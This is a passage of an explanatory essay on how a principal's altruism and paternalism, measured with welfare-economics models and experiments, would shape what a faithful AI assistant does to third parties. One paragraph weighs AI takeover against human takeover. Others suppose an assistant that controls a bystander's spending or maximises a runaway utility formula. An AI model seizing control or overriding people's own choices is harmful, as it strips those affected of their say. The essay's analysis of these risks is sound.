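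The tasks also differed. Lying about a die roll costs the experimenters money, while refusing to cooperate hurts another player, and a cooperative driver may hope the others will cooperate in return. Neither experiment measures α directly. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give people the same dilemma with the same victim and change only the form of the instructions.

Until someone does, it seems safer to expect the less favorable result from today's assistants, because people mostly give them goals. Ana will tell hers to get a good price for the car, but she is unlikely to say how much of the gain to leave for the buyer. If the assistant asked her that once, before it had a buyer or an offer, she would be in roughly the position of de Melo's programmers.

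### Who becomes the principal

An average for the whole population, however accurate, would be the wrong number if principals are not average people. But some writers find even the average worrying. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that if alignment succeeds, people will use AI mainly to increase their own consumption. He points to how they use money now. In Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2019, the median American household put about 3.1% of its spending into gifts and charity. If we treat everyone outside the household as one person, the windfall formula gives an α of about 0.03 for all of them together.

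Barnett expects aligned AI to work like a large increase in wealth, and he notes that people today are far richer than their ancestors without having become selfless. He also thinks the market will reinforce this, because buyers want a system that works for them, much as employers want workers who serve them rather than humanity in general. His main example is that most people dislike the suffering of farm animals but eat meat anyway, because they don't care enough to give it up.

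One reply is that after enough growth, people may have everything they want for themselves and would then spend mostly on whatever moral aims they have. Barnett answers that nobody has shown that people reach such a point, and that it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share of their income than their ancestors did. The log formula supports him, since it implies that Ana wants to keep the same share however rich she gets. The tax data Becker cited, in which giving rose faster than income, are weak evidence against him.

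Another reply, which Barnett partly accepts, is that selfishness doesn't have to hurt anyone. A world where everyone is rich and spends the money on themselves is not clearly worse than one where they all spend it on each other. If technology makes a harm cheap to avoid, even people who care only a little will avoid it. Good substitutes for meat would help animals without making anybody kinder. But Barnett warns that there may not always be a cheap alternative. A mildly selfish principal may be quite tolerable for Ben, who can earn and trade for himself, but the argument about selfishness is more serious for those who have nothing to offer.

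In the research group Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson considers a much more extreme principal, someone who uses AI to seize control of the world. People vary enormously in kindness, and he thinks those willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which would make α negative for some of their victims. But he points out that cruel people are often cruel because it gets them something, and a ruler with total control and great wealth has less to gain from cruelty. On balance, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

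Readers disputed this in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One objected that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI that has escaped its intended goals might want anything. This commenter argued that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want comes from other people, so even a tyrant would keep others alive. Another commenter replied that no one has ever held that much power, so there is little evidence about what such a person would do. Past conquerors needed allies and had to treat at least some people well. A ruler with capable AI might not need anybody, and might even prefer the company of AIs. Also, some of what people want from each other, such as fear and submission, is bad for those who have to provide it.

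Davidson's point about selection holds whichever kind of takeover is worse, and it applies in a milder form to ordinary assistants. Suppose that 23% of people are completely selfish, as among Andreoni and Miller's students, and that selfish people are three times as likely as others to get an assistant with few restrictions. Then 47% of those assistants' principals are completely selfish. The factor of three is invented, and the real one could be smaller or even below one, since some people would want a powerful assistant to do good. But an assessor who uses the population average assumes that the factor is exactly one.

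### Working with a rough number

With so much uncertainty, the assessor should work out what happens at each end of the range and only then ask how likely each end is. Using the middle of the range can hide most of the danger to Ben. Suppose Ana's α is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.49, and her assistant has become able to divide the whole 100 as she likes. At the average α of 0.25, Ben would keep his 20, but he will actually get either 1 or 33. The average of those is 17, but because his utility is logarithmic, the low outcome hurts him much more than the high one helps, and he would do as well with a guaranteed 5.7.

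Sometimes a wide range for α is enough to tell whether Ana would give Ben anything. If Ben had only 2 and Ana had 98, she would give him something at any α above about 0.02, which includes both 0.1 and 0.5. If they had 20 and 80, the threshold would be 0.25, in the middle of the range the experiments suggest, so better evidence about Ana would be worth getting.

Larger stakes call for more caution. The experiments involved a few dollars, but an assistant may handle someone's life savings. In List's games, nearly twice as many people took the full $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the limit. List suggests that people's moral reluctance to take is roughly the same whatever the amount, so a gain of $5 can outweigh it when a gain of $1 can't. The groups had only about 50 people each, but if this is right, Ana's scruples could stop her from cheating Ben out of a small sum but not out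 of his house, if the assistant finds a way to get it.

Finally, Ana's α varies from person to person. In experiments by Hoffman and colleagues, dictators gave about half as much when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. When Bohnet and Frey let dictators see the recipient and learn a little about them, the average gift rose to 52%. An assistant that trades online will mostly affect people Ana never meets. If her α is 0.5 for Ben and 0.01 for a stranger as rich as she is, she will accept the stranger losing up to 100 units for each unit she gains, as long as the amounts are small. An estimate based on how she treats her neighbours would be far too high for the stranger.

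The assistant partly controls the distance. It can tell Ana only that it has an offer of $14,999 for the car, or it can add that the buyer is a retired man who needs the car to get to the hospital three times a week. If she knows this, she may tell the assistant to ask for less.

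## Find out whether the goodwill respects what others want

Ana might lower the price of the car because of the retired buyer's hospital visits. She might also decide that a man that ill shouldn't be driving, and tell the assistant to turn him down. She would be acting out of concern for him in both cases, but he would welcome only the lower price.

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that Ana wants Ben to have more of whatever he wants. Economists usually call this preference-respecting altruism non-paternalistic. If Ana's altruism is paternalistic, she wants Ben to have what she thinks is good for him, whatever he prefers. An assistant that serves her faithfully will act on whichever kind of altruism she has.

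### Two ways of caring about Ben

Until now x_B has been a sum of money. Let it now be a list of what Ben consumes, such as medicine, meals out and evenings at the cinema. If Ana respects his preferences, her overall utility has the form

W(x_A, u_B(x_B)),

where u_B is Ben's private utility and W rises when u_B rises. What is on the list matters to her only because of how well it suits him. If she is paternalistic, her overall utility has the form

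W(x_A, x_B),

and she has opinions about the list itself. This formula is the more general one, since her opinions might happen to match Ben's.

In *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, Pollak (2002) writes the two forms in much this way for a husband and wife, calling the first "deferential" and the second "nondeferential". His example of nondeferential concern is a wife who wants her husband to jog because it is good for him, though he would rather watch television. Becker counts only deferential people as altruists, which is odd because it excludes the wife who worries about her husband's health but includes a man who gives his wife's utility almost no weight.

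One choice can show that Ana is paternalistic. If two options for Ben require the same sacrifice from her and leave her own life the same, but she prefers the one he ranks lower, her concern doesn't fully respect his preferences.

She has to know how Ben ranks the options, though. If she gives him a gym membership when he would have preferred cinema tickets, she may have thought he liked the gym. An assessor can tell her what he prefers and see whether she changes the gift. Spite would also lead her to pick the option he likes less, so the assessor can ask whether she believes her choice is better for him.

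The assistant faces the same ambiguity when it learns from Ana's past behaviour, because ten years of gym memberships fit both formulas. Suppose it knows Ben better than she does and can tell that he would prefer cinema tickets. It will send them if it concludes that Ana respects his wishes. If it concludes that she wants him fit, it will keep sending gym memberships and may look for ways to make him use them.

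### A gift of 12 and an order to spend 12

Suppose Ben has 20 and divides it between health goods, h, and leisure, l. His private utility is

u_B = ¼ ln h + ¾ ln l.

With this formula, he spends a quarter of his money on health however much he has, so he now spends 5 on health and 15 on leisure. If he can spend a sum m as he likes, u_B equals ln m plus a constant, so the earlier calculations about money still hold.

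Now Ana gives him 12 in health goods, which he can't resell. With 12 in cash he would have had 32 and spent 8 of it on health. As it is, he has 12 in health goods and spends all of his own 20 on leisure. The value of the gift to him depends on the sum m that would make him equally well off if he could spend it freely:

ln m + ¼ ln ¼ + ¾ ln ¾ = ¼ ln 12 + ¾ ln 20.

This gives an m of about 30.9, so the gift is worth 10.9 to him. He would have preferred the 12 in cash, but he is glad to accept.

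If the assistant instead makes him spend 12 of his own 20 on health, he has 8 left for leisure. He is then as well off as if he had 15.5 to spend freely, so he has lost the equivalent of about 4.5.

| What happens | Health | Leisure | Equivalent in free cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Ana gives 12 in cash | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Ana gives 12 in health goods | 12 | 20 | 30.9 |
| Ben must spend 12 of his own money on health | 12 | 8 | 15.5 |

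Currie and Gahvari (2008), in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, make the general argument that cash is always at least as good for a recipient as goods of the same value, because the recipient can use the cash to buy those goods. Cash is strictly better only when the gift of goods exceeds what the recipient would have bought anyway, which for Ben happens above about 6.7 in health goods. Below that, he moves his own money to leisure. If he can resell the goods at full price, they are as good as cash.

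The loss from getting goods instead of cash can be very small. In one of Currie and Gahvari's examples, a person with 100 receives 125 worth of a good but would have bought only 112.5 of it if given the money instead. By the same method used for Ben, the gift is worth about 123.6 to this person, a loss of around 1%.

Ben can also refuse a gift, so he never has to end up worse off than he was with his original 20. A restriction can leave him worse off than that. If the assistant made him spend 19 of his 20 on health, he would be as badly off as if he had 3.7 to spend freely.

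Restrictions are also much cheaper for Ana. Suppose she thinks that three fifths of Ben's spending should go on health, so that her overall utility is

ln(x_A) + α(0.6 ln h + 0.4 ln l).

If she could decide how Ben spent his 20, she would choose 12 for health and 8 for leisure. She would want this at any α above zero, because it costs her nothing. She starts to give him money only when α passes 0.25. So at α = 0.01 she would give him nothing, but she would be pleased if the assistant rearranged his spending, for example by recommending only health products when he asks for advice, or by persuading his insurer to make an exercise plan a condition of cover.

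Moderate generosity doesn't make up for this. Suppose the assistant can control all of Ben's spending and Ana's α is 0.3. She adds 3.1 to his 20 and decides how he spends the total, which leaves him with the equivalent of 17.9. Ben gains only if her α is above about 0.35. These are inferences from the model, and the figures depend on how much her idea of a good life differs from his.

### Why tied gifts are often larger

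Pollak proposed a model of paternalistic giving in his 1988 paper *Tied Transfers and Paternalistic Preferences*. A tied transfer is a gift that the recipient can use only for a particular purpose. Pollak notes that parents who would gladly cover college fees or help with a house purchase may refuse to buy their child a luxury car or a round-the-world holiday. According to *Paternalistic preferences, interpersonal transfers and reciprocity* (1994), the parents in his model care about their children's utility, as parents do in Becker's model, but they also care directly about how much of certain goods their children consume.

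This kind of concern changes how much people give. Suppose α = 0.5. If Ana can give only money, she gives Ben 13.3 whether she respects his preferences or would like him to spend three fifths on health. He will spend a quarter of it on health either way, and an extra unit is worth the same to her in both cases. Now suppose she can give only health goods. If she respects his preferences, her gift g satisfies

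1/(80 − g) = (0.5 × 0.25)/g,

so she gives 8.9. She gives less than before because he has less use for the gift. If she is paternalistic, 0.6 replaces 0.25 and she gives 18.5.

So an assessor could check whether she gives more or less when she can tie her gifts to something she approves of. Jacobsson and colleagues (2007) ran an experiment of this kind, and *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) cites it as evidence that people are paternalistic about others' health. Subjects could donate to a smoker with diabetes who was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the market price, so the smoker would rather have had the price of the patches in cash.

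Some subjects could give a diabetic smoker only money, and others could give only nicotine patches. Average donations were 40% larger in the group that gave patches. When subjects could give either, more than 90% of donations were in patches. The result held when the experimenters changed the wording, replaced the money with food stamps, or replaced the patches with exercise. But a diabetic smoker is an unusually sympathetic case for paternalism, since donors may have blamed addiction for the patient's low willingness to pay for patches. The experiment doesn't show that people would be as keen to direct a healthy neighbour's spending.

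Ben can be slightly better off with tied gifts than under a rule that forces Ana's assistant to give cash. If paternalistic Ana gives him 18.5 in health goods, he ends up with the equivalent of 34.4, compared with 33.3 if she could give only money.

But a large tied gift is poor evidence that Ana will protect the rest of what Ben has. After giving him 18.5 in health goods, she has 61.5 left, and another unit for herself is worth about 0.016 to her. Ben spends all his own money on leisure, so another unit of his money is worth only 0.5 × 0.4/20, or 0.01, to her. She would therefore accept a project that cost his café up to 1.6 units for each unit it earned her. If she gave him money and respected his preferences, she would count a unit lost by him the same as a unit lost by her.

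### Why people restrict each other's choices

A gift limits Ben's choices only over the gift itself. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) studied what people do when they can take away someone else's options. They recruited 303 people in Cologne as "Choice Architects", who decided which of three options a later participant, the Chooser, could choose from. Each option combined a payment that day with another six months later, and a larger early payment meant a smaller total. In one set, the options were nothing now and €15 later, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later.

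The experiment ruled out several ordinary reasons for interfering. Choice Architects earned the same whatever they did. They could send the Chooser a message or mark an option as a bad idea, so they didn't need to remove an option to express an opinion. Removing an option also couldn't spare the Chooser any temptation, because each Chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the highest-ranked available option.

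Even so, the Choice Architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. About 45% of them restricted only impatient choices, while 38% never removed anything. They mostly meant well. In 65% of the cases where they had restricted someone, they said the smaller set of options was better for that person, and in about a quarter they said it was worse. One said he wanted to protect the Chooser from himself.

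Many economists would justify such a restriction as a way to correct present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what is available right now. But the Choice Architects interfered at least as much when all the payments were delayed by another week. If they had been trying to correct that bias, they should have interfered less in that case, because no payment was immediate.

Participants' own habits explained more, since those who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience on others. Among those who restricted anyone, the most patient let Choosers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that people try to bring others' choices into line with their own ideals. If participants had been trying to protect others from weaknesses they saw in themselves, the impatient ones should have been stricter.

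People who restrict others still consider what those others want. In some rounds, the Choice Architects learned how Choosers described themselves, and were stricter with impatient people who said they often regretted their decisions than with those who said they were happy as they were. In *Doing good with other people's money*, an experiment with students of economics and environmental science, participants were also generally willing to let others choose, but only within limits. The economics students were no less likely than the others to restrict people, although economics usually treats consumers as the best judges of their own interests.

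The participants who never removed an option matter most for Ana's assistant. When the experimenters made them pick one option for the Chooser, their judgments of what was best looked much like everyone else's. They had opinions about how others should live but chose not to impose them. If Ana is like this, an assistant that learns what she thinks is good for Ben and acts to bring it about will control him in a way she never would. The assistant has to learn how she feels about interfering as well as what she thinks he should do.

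### Concern for someone's safety alone

Many people feel most entitled to overrule others on matters of safety. Suppose a sprinkler system for Ben's café costs 15, and he would pay at most 10 for it. If Ana respects his preferences, she counts the extra safety at 10α and his lost money at 15α, so she doesn't want him to buy it. If she cares only about his safety, she wants him to buy it at any price, as long as he pays.

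Governments face this question when they decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. They usually start from what people would pay to reduce their own risk, then must decide whether to add what people would pay to make others safer. *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) proves that, within a utilitarian framework, governments should count this concern for others in full if and only if it is exclusively about safety, meaning that people are indifferent to everything else that affects others' well-being. People who also care about others' money will mind what the project costs those others.

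Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extends the analysis to a wider range of concerns. Long (2013), in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, sets out the resulting formula. In a simple version where everyone is alike, each person cares about x other people and counts another's safety s times as much as their own and another's money w times as much. The value that people place on their own safety should then be multiplied by

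(1 + xs)/(1 + xw).

If s and w are equal, the multiplier is 1 and concern for others makes no difference. If w is zero, the multiplier takes its full value of 1 + xs.

Now suppose two neighbours would each pay 10 for their own share of a safety project, with s = 0.5 and w = 0.2. The multiplier is 1.25, so the project is worthwhile at up to 12.5 each. If it costs 12 each, each neighbour loses 2 by their private standards but gains 2.6 (5 − 2.4) from what happens to the other, so both would vote for it.

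To find out whether people's concern for others leans towards safety, Long analysed the answers of 496 Americans. They imagined dividing ten medical or safety products between themselves and another person. Each product would cut its user's risk of dying over the next ten years by one in 1,000. They also imagined dividing ten lottery tickets, each with a one in 1,000 chance of winning $25,000. They were considerably more generous with the safety products than with the tickets, and Long estimates a multiplier well above 1.

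The choices were hypothetical, and people may feel worse admitting that they would keep all the safety than admitting that they would keep all the lottery tickets. But the finding fits the experiment with nicotine patches. If both results hold, many principals will want bystanders to be safer than the bystanders would choose to be at their own expense.

### When liberty conflicts with agreement

The neighbours' project is a Pareto improvement if we go by overall utility, even though each of them is worse off in private. The economist Amartya Sen had found a more general conflict in 1970, between letting people decide their own affairs and doing what everyone prefers. As Mori describes the result, no rule for ranking social outcomes can meet all of these conditions:

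- For each person there is at least one pair of options that the rule ranks as that person does.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- The rule works whatever preferences people have.

The conflict can arise over a bottle of wine. Ana can drink it, Ben can drink it, or they can pour it away. Ana disapproves of drinking, so her first choice is to pour it away, but she would rather drink it herself than let Ben drink it. Ben thinks Ana needs to relax, so his first choice is for her to drink it. His second is to drink it himself, and his last is to pour it away, because he hates waste.

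Ana would rather pour the wine away than drink it, and that choice is her business, so pouring it away ranks above Ana drinking it. Ben would rather drink it than pour it away, and that choice is his business, so Ben drinking it ranks above pouring it away. Ben drinking it therefore ranks above Ana drinking it. But both of them would rather Ana drank it than Ben did, so the ranking is circular.

The circle disappears if either of them respects the other's preferences. If Ana respected Ben's, she would rather let him enjoy the wine than pour it away, and she would no longer want to drink it to keep it from him.

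Their assistants could arrange a bargain, but enforcing it would mean policing the kind of private choice that Sen's first condition is meant to protect. Ana would drink the wine and Ben would give up his claim to it, which both prefer to Ben drinking it. Once Ana had the bottle, though, she would want to pour it down the sink, so Ben would have to check that she drank it.

Mori keeps liberty and gives up the rule that a ranking must always follow unanimous preferences. Each person has their own outcome, such as what they consume, and a social outcome lists everyone's individual outcomes. A ranking satisfies "individual sovereignty" if it matches Ben's preference whenever two prospects differ only in what happens to Ben. Prospects can involve risk, so a law that makes Ben wear a seat belt can violate his sovereignty if he would rather take the risk, even if everyone, including Ben, agrees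 that he is better off uninjured.

Mori's first theorem assumes that society ranks risky prospects by expected utility and that people's concern for their own outcomes is separable from their concern for others'. Under these assumptions, society respects individual sovereignty if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of everyone's private utilities, with positive weights. The sum excludes people's opinions about how others should live, though their concern for others can still influence how much weight each person gets. In the safety example, such a society would reject the project that both neighbours want, because it lowers both private utilities.

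Mori acknowledges this drawback and reports a contrasting result by Eden and Piacquadio (2026). In their model, if social welfare rises whenever anyone's overall utility does, then it depends almost entirely on people's concern for others and hardly at all on their preferences about their own lives. Anyone who wants to give full weight to both has to explain which of these results they would give up.

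How much weight each person gets is a separate problem. Mori's second theorem covers three or more people who all care about each other and respect each other's private preferences. It gives conditions under which society must set the relative weight of any two people to the geometric mean of the relative weights everyone gives them. If two people count Ben the same as Ana and a third counts him an eighth as much, society counts him half as much, since the cube root of ⅛ is ½. Mori warns that this lets prejudice affect the weights, and that someone with a large family or many friends could get more weight than someone who is alone.

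Mori's first theorem suggests a way to use Ana's goodwill without her opinions about what is good for Ben. The assistant could keep her α but evaluate Ben's life with Ben's own utility function. This is an inference, since the theorem is about social decisions and Ana is only one person. The change would protect Ben from having to spend 12 on health, but he could also lose the large gifts that Ana makes only because she can attach conditions to them. It would therefore be better to apply this approach to restrictions than to gifts.

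Sovereignty is also weaker when outcomes are linked. Mori extends the first theorem to cases in which some combinations of outcomes are impossible, and finds that the strength of the condition depends on which combinations remain. If there is only one market stall and Ben gets it, someone else doesn't, so his right to decide what affects only him can't settle who gets it.

### When overriding Ben might help him

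The case for paternalism begins with people's mistakes, but a mistake justifies overriding someone only if there is no time to warn them or they can't make use of the warning. Ben may be about to buy a herbal remedy without knowing that it interferes with his heart medicine. He wants to stay well, so stopping the sale would serve his own aim. But warning him would usually serve it just as well, and it would let him buy the remedy anyway if he has a reason that Ana doesn't know about.

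Addiction is harder, because Ben may want different things at different times. He might ask everyone in the morning not to give him cigarettes, then beg for one in the evening. If Ana's assistant refuses him because of what he said in the morning, it is still acting on his preferences, though it has to decide which of them to trust. If it refuses only because Ana disapproves of smoking, it is acting on Ana's preferences, not Ben's.

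Even an altruist who respects others' preferences can't simply defer to them when children are involved. A small child can't judge what school or medicine is worth, and money meant for the child goes to the parents. Currie and Gahvari consider paternalistic arguments especially strong here, since parents may not take full account of their children's interests. Governments seem to agree, since by Currie and Gahvari's figures about 93% of American public transfers to children in 2002 were in kind, counting public schools. If Ben has a daughter, Ana's assistant might do better to pay for the girl's school lunches than to send Ben the money, even if he would prefer the money.

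People who override others make mistakes too. Ambuehl and colleagues found that their Choice Architects wrongly expected others to choose much as they did themselves. The least patient expected unrestricted Choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient expected. As a result, patient Choice Architects were more likely to underestimate how many people their limits would affect. Among those who set limits, about 30% of the most patient quarter made this mistake, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

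A capable assistant could correct some of this, because it could predict Ben's behavior much better than Ana can. But better predictions wouldn't change her ideals. If she thinks he should save more, the assistant would use an accurate forecast of his spending to work out exactly where to stop him.

What Ben says about himself is more useful. The Choice Architects eased their limits for impatient people who said they were happy with their choices, so Ana may relent too if the assistant tells her Ben is content. If she still wants to restrict him and can't point to any fact he has missed, she is probably acting on her own ideals.

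## Work out what happens when people care about each other

So far Ben has cared only about his own life. If he is also fond of Ana, her good fortune makes him happier, and because she cares how happy he is, his pleasure makes her happier too. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) describes two such people going out to dinner. Each enjoys the meal and also the other's enjoyment, which depends partly on their own. It isn't obvious that this feedback settles on a definite amount of happiness, and if it doesn't, an assistant can't maximise that happiness.

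### Solving the circle

Write u_A and u_B for Ana's and Ben's private utilities, and U_A and U_B for their overall utilities. Ana gives Ben's overall utility a weight of a, and he gives hers a weight of b:

U_A = u_A + aU_B

U_B = u_B + bU_A.

If we put the second equation into the first, we get U_A = u_A + au_B + abU_A, and therefore

U_A = (u_A + au_B)/(1 − ab).

Ben's formula is the same with the letters swapped. When a and b are both 0.5, U_A is 1.33u_A + 0.67u_B.

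To see where those numbers come from, suppose Ana's private utility rises by 1. Ben is pleased for her, so his overall utility rises by 0.5. That raises hers by another 0.25, which raises his by another 0.125, and so on. In total, her overall utility rises by 1.33 and his by 0.67.

Ben's affection makes Ana happier but doesn't change how she wants to divide the money. Dividing by 1 − ab changes the size of U_A but not which outcome makes it largest, and the weight on u_B relative to u_A is still a. At a = 0.5, her assistant would therefore still send Ben 13.3. With two people, a affects Ana's choice in the same way as α, so the earlier figures still hold.

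Researchers disagree about whether the weight should apply to Ben's overall utility or only to his private utility. Simon and colleagues report that Bell and Keeney argue for private utility, which avoids double counting and endless comparisons. Simon and colleagues prefer overall utility because it captures Ben's preferences more fully, including his wishes for other people. The choice doesn't affect any decision when only Ana and Ben are involved, but it can matter a great deal with three or more people.

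In both versions, Ana and Ben have to measure Ben's life on the same scale. With logarithms, going from 10 to 20 is as large an improvement for Ben as going from 20 to 40. Simon and colleagues prove that two altruists can share one scale for each person's life only if they agree on comparisons like this. If Ana thinks the first improvement matters far more than the second, the assistant can't use the same u_B for both of them.

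### When affection is too strong

The formula fails when ab = 1, because the denominator is zero. If each person cares about the other's overall utility exactly as much as their own, adding the two equations gives u_A + u_B = 0, so there is no solution unless their private utilities cancel out. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, borrow an example from the economist David Pearce in which each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, which no two numbers can satisfy.

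When a and b are both positive and ab is above 1, there is a solution, but it makes no sense. With a = b = 2,

U_A = −(u_A + 2u_B)/3.

According to this formula, two people who adore each other would both be happier if either of them became poorer. Pearce explained the problem by following the effects back and forth. If Ana loses 1, Ben loses 2, then Ana loses another 4 and Ben another 8. These losses grow without end, but the formula still gives a finite value for each person's happiness. An assistant that maximised those values would try to make both people as poor as possible.

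The formula still works when one person's concern is very strong, as long as the other's is weak enough. With a = 3 and b = 0.2, Ana cares about Ben three times as much as she does about herself, but ab is only 0.6.

More complicated formulas can have several solutions. Ray and Vohra take an example from Vásquez and Weretka in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities can then be 0, or both can be 1, so two people who love each other might both be miserable or both be happy in the same circumstances. An assistant that knew only their circumstances couldn't tell which.

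In the LessWrong discussion *Taking into account another's preferences*, one commenter suggested that if AIs cared about each other's utility functions as such, their utilities could truly explode in this way, which might be a reason not to design them like that. The commenter doubted that people care about each other in this sense, and thought they care about each other's happiness and well-being instead. If Ana and Ben both had assistants, and each assistant scored outcomes partly by the other's score, the developers would have to keep the product of the two weights below 1. They could avoid the problem by having each assistant count the other person's private utility instead, which creates no loop, whatever the weights.

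### More than two people

For a larger group, we can list everyone's private utilities in a column u and their overall utilities in a column U. The weights go in a table A, where each row shows how much one person cares about each of the others. Then

U = u + AU, which means U = (I − A)⁻¹u,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the effects die out as they pass from person to person, (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on. The first term is each person's own private utility, the second is their concern for others, and the third is their concern for the people those others care about.

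If no weight is negative, the effects die out whenever each person's weights on everyone else add up to less than 1, because each round of pleasure is then smaller than the one before. They can also die out when the weights add up to more than 1, as Ana's weight of 3 shows. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies such systems with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, in which, roughly, each diagonal entry is larger than the rest of its row combined. It extends the theory to infinite matrices to cover endless chains of parents and children. *Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence* (Hori, 2001) also gives conditions under which preference-respecting altruists have well-defined utility functions.

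In a larger group, Ana can end up caring about someone she has never met. If she gives Ben's overall utility a weight of 0.5, and he gives his daughter's a weight of 0.8, Ana gives the daughter's private utility a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An assistant that counted only Ben's private utility would ignore his daughter.

Small weights can also add up. Suppose eleven neighbours each give a weight of 0.09 to the overall utility of each of the other ten. Each of them then values every other neighbour's private utility at about 0.47 of their own. At 0.1 each, every neighbour's weights add up to 1 and there is no longer a sensible solution. An assessor who learns that Ana's weight on Ben is 0.09 therefore needs to know whether it applies to his private utility or his overall utility. If it applies to his private utility, she is well below the dividing line of 0.25 and gives him nothing, but if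 it applies to his overall utility and the neighbours all care about each other, she may be well above the line.

### Why a well-meaning principal wastes nothing

Suppose Ana's overall utility depends only on people's private utilities. It rises when her own rises, and it never falls when somebody else's rises. Let X be her favourite of the outcomes the assistant could bring about. If another available outcome, Y, gave everyone a higher private utility, Ana's overall utility would be higher at Y too, because her own private utility would be higher and other people's gains couldn't lower her overall utility. But then X wouldn't be her favourite, so there can't be any such Y.

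This proof works for any strength of goodwill and doesn't need logarithms. It also covers people who care about each other's overall utility, as long as no weight is negative and the repeated effects shrink toward zero. Every entry in the sum I + A + A² + … is then zero or positive, so nobody's private gain reduces Ana's overall utility.

If Ana is completely indifferent to Ben, some waste is still possible, because the proof rules out only waste that leaves everyone worse off. She won't mind whether the assistant gives her old bicycle to Ben or takes it to the dump, since the gift would help him but not her. If she put even a tiny positive weight on Ben, she would prefer to give him the bicycle.

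The result doesn't show that Ben gains compared with his baseline. At α = 0.1, an assistant that could divide everything would waste nothing but would still cut Ben from 20 to 9.1.

Ben can lose even if the assistant can't take his money. Suppose the garden parties would earn Ana 1 and cost his café 2. At α = 0.1 she would go ahead, leaving her with 81 and him with 18. The assistant can do better for her by offering to cancel the parties if Ben pays her 1.9. That leaves her with 81.9 and him with 18.1. Both are better off than with the parties, and the deal avoids the net loss of 1, but Ben has 1.9 less than he would with no parties and no deal.

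Ben's concern for Ana can hide a loss to him. Suppose Ana gives Ben's private utility a weight of 0.05 and he gives hers a weight of 0.5, and the assistant finds a project that doubles her wealth to 160 but cuts his to 15. His private utility falls by 0.29, but his overall utility rises because half of Ana's gain is 0.35. Measured by overall utility, the project is a Pareto improvement, and would be even if it left him with only 14.2. If he cared nothing for Ana, the same project would count as harming him. An assessor who looked only at overall utility would therefore let the assistant take more from kind bystanders than from indifferent ones. It seems fairer to measure Ben's loss in private utility and let him decide whether to bear it for Ana's sake.

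The proof fails if Ana is paternalistic. Suppose the assistant can make Ben spend 12 of his 20 on health, as in the earlier example, which leaves him with the equivalent of 15.5. He offers Ana 4 to let him spend the other 16 as he likes. This would raise both their private utilities, but at α = 0.2 Ana refuses because he would spend only 4 on health.

It also fails if she is malicious. With an α of −0.2, she would turn down a project that earned her 5 and Ben 10, because his gain would annoy her more than her own would please her.

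### Bargaining between people who care

If Ana and Ben are both selfish, every way of dividing the whole 100 is efficient. Pollak proves that altruism makes some of these divisions inefficient and never makes an inefficient one efficient. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and Ana has 80. She would rather keep only 66.7 and Ben wants more than his 20, so both prefer that she give him some. If she has 50, each wants more, so any change in the division makes one of them worse off.

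Ana's ideal share for herself is 1/(1 + a), and Ben's ideal share for her is b/(1 + b). The efficient divisions lie between the two.

| Who cares | Ana's amount in efficient divisions of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 to 100 |
| Only Ana, with a weight of 0.5 | 0 to 66.7 |
| Only Ben, with a weight of 0.5 | 33.3 to 100 |
| Both, with weights of 0.5 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| Both, with weights of 0.9 | 47.4 to 52.6 |

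If Ana and Ben reach an efficient agreement on dividing the whole 100, Ben gets at least 33.3 when Ana's weight is 0.5, however well her assistant bargains. If her weight is 0.1, an efficient agreement could leave him with 9.1. Ben's own concern for Ana doesn't protect him, because it only rules out divisions in which she gets very little.

Pollak thinks altruism helps explain why spouses with little bargaining power often do better than selfish models predict. Before 1870, married women in England and Wales could not own property and had no right to their own earnings. Divorce was hardly a threat either, since there were fewer than 1,000 a year until 1918. Pollak also uses the example of permanent disability, where a selfish spouse could not credibly promise years of support to a disabled partner who could never repay it. These examples make altruism plausible, but custom or fear of the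 neighbours' disapproval might explain some of this behaviour.

As both weights rise, the efficient range shrinks until the two ideals meet, which in the log example happens when ab = 1. Pollak calls this "super altruism". Beyond that point, each wants the other to have the larger share, which Becker called "excessive altruism". If both weights are 2 and apply to private utility, the efficient range is again 33.3 to 66.7, but now Ana would like to keep 33.3 and Ben would like her to have 66.7.

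Bergstrom (1971), in *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange*, called excessive altruism a puzzling case. He showed that, assuming there is none, pairs of people who care about each other can reach a competitive equilibrium in which they also exchange gifts. His later paper *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* poses a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. *Mutually altruistic trends in resources allocation* shows that the transition point Bergstrom found in such relationships also exists for general utility functions. Pollak uses the example of O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", in which a husband and wife each sell a treasured possession to buy the other a present. He considers excessive altruism of little practical importance, and few assessors are likely to meet a principal who insists on having less than Ben wants her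 to have.

### Why markets can still fail altruists

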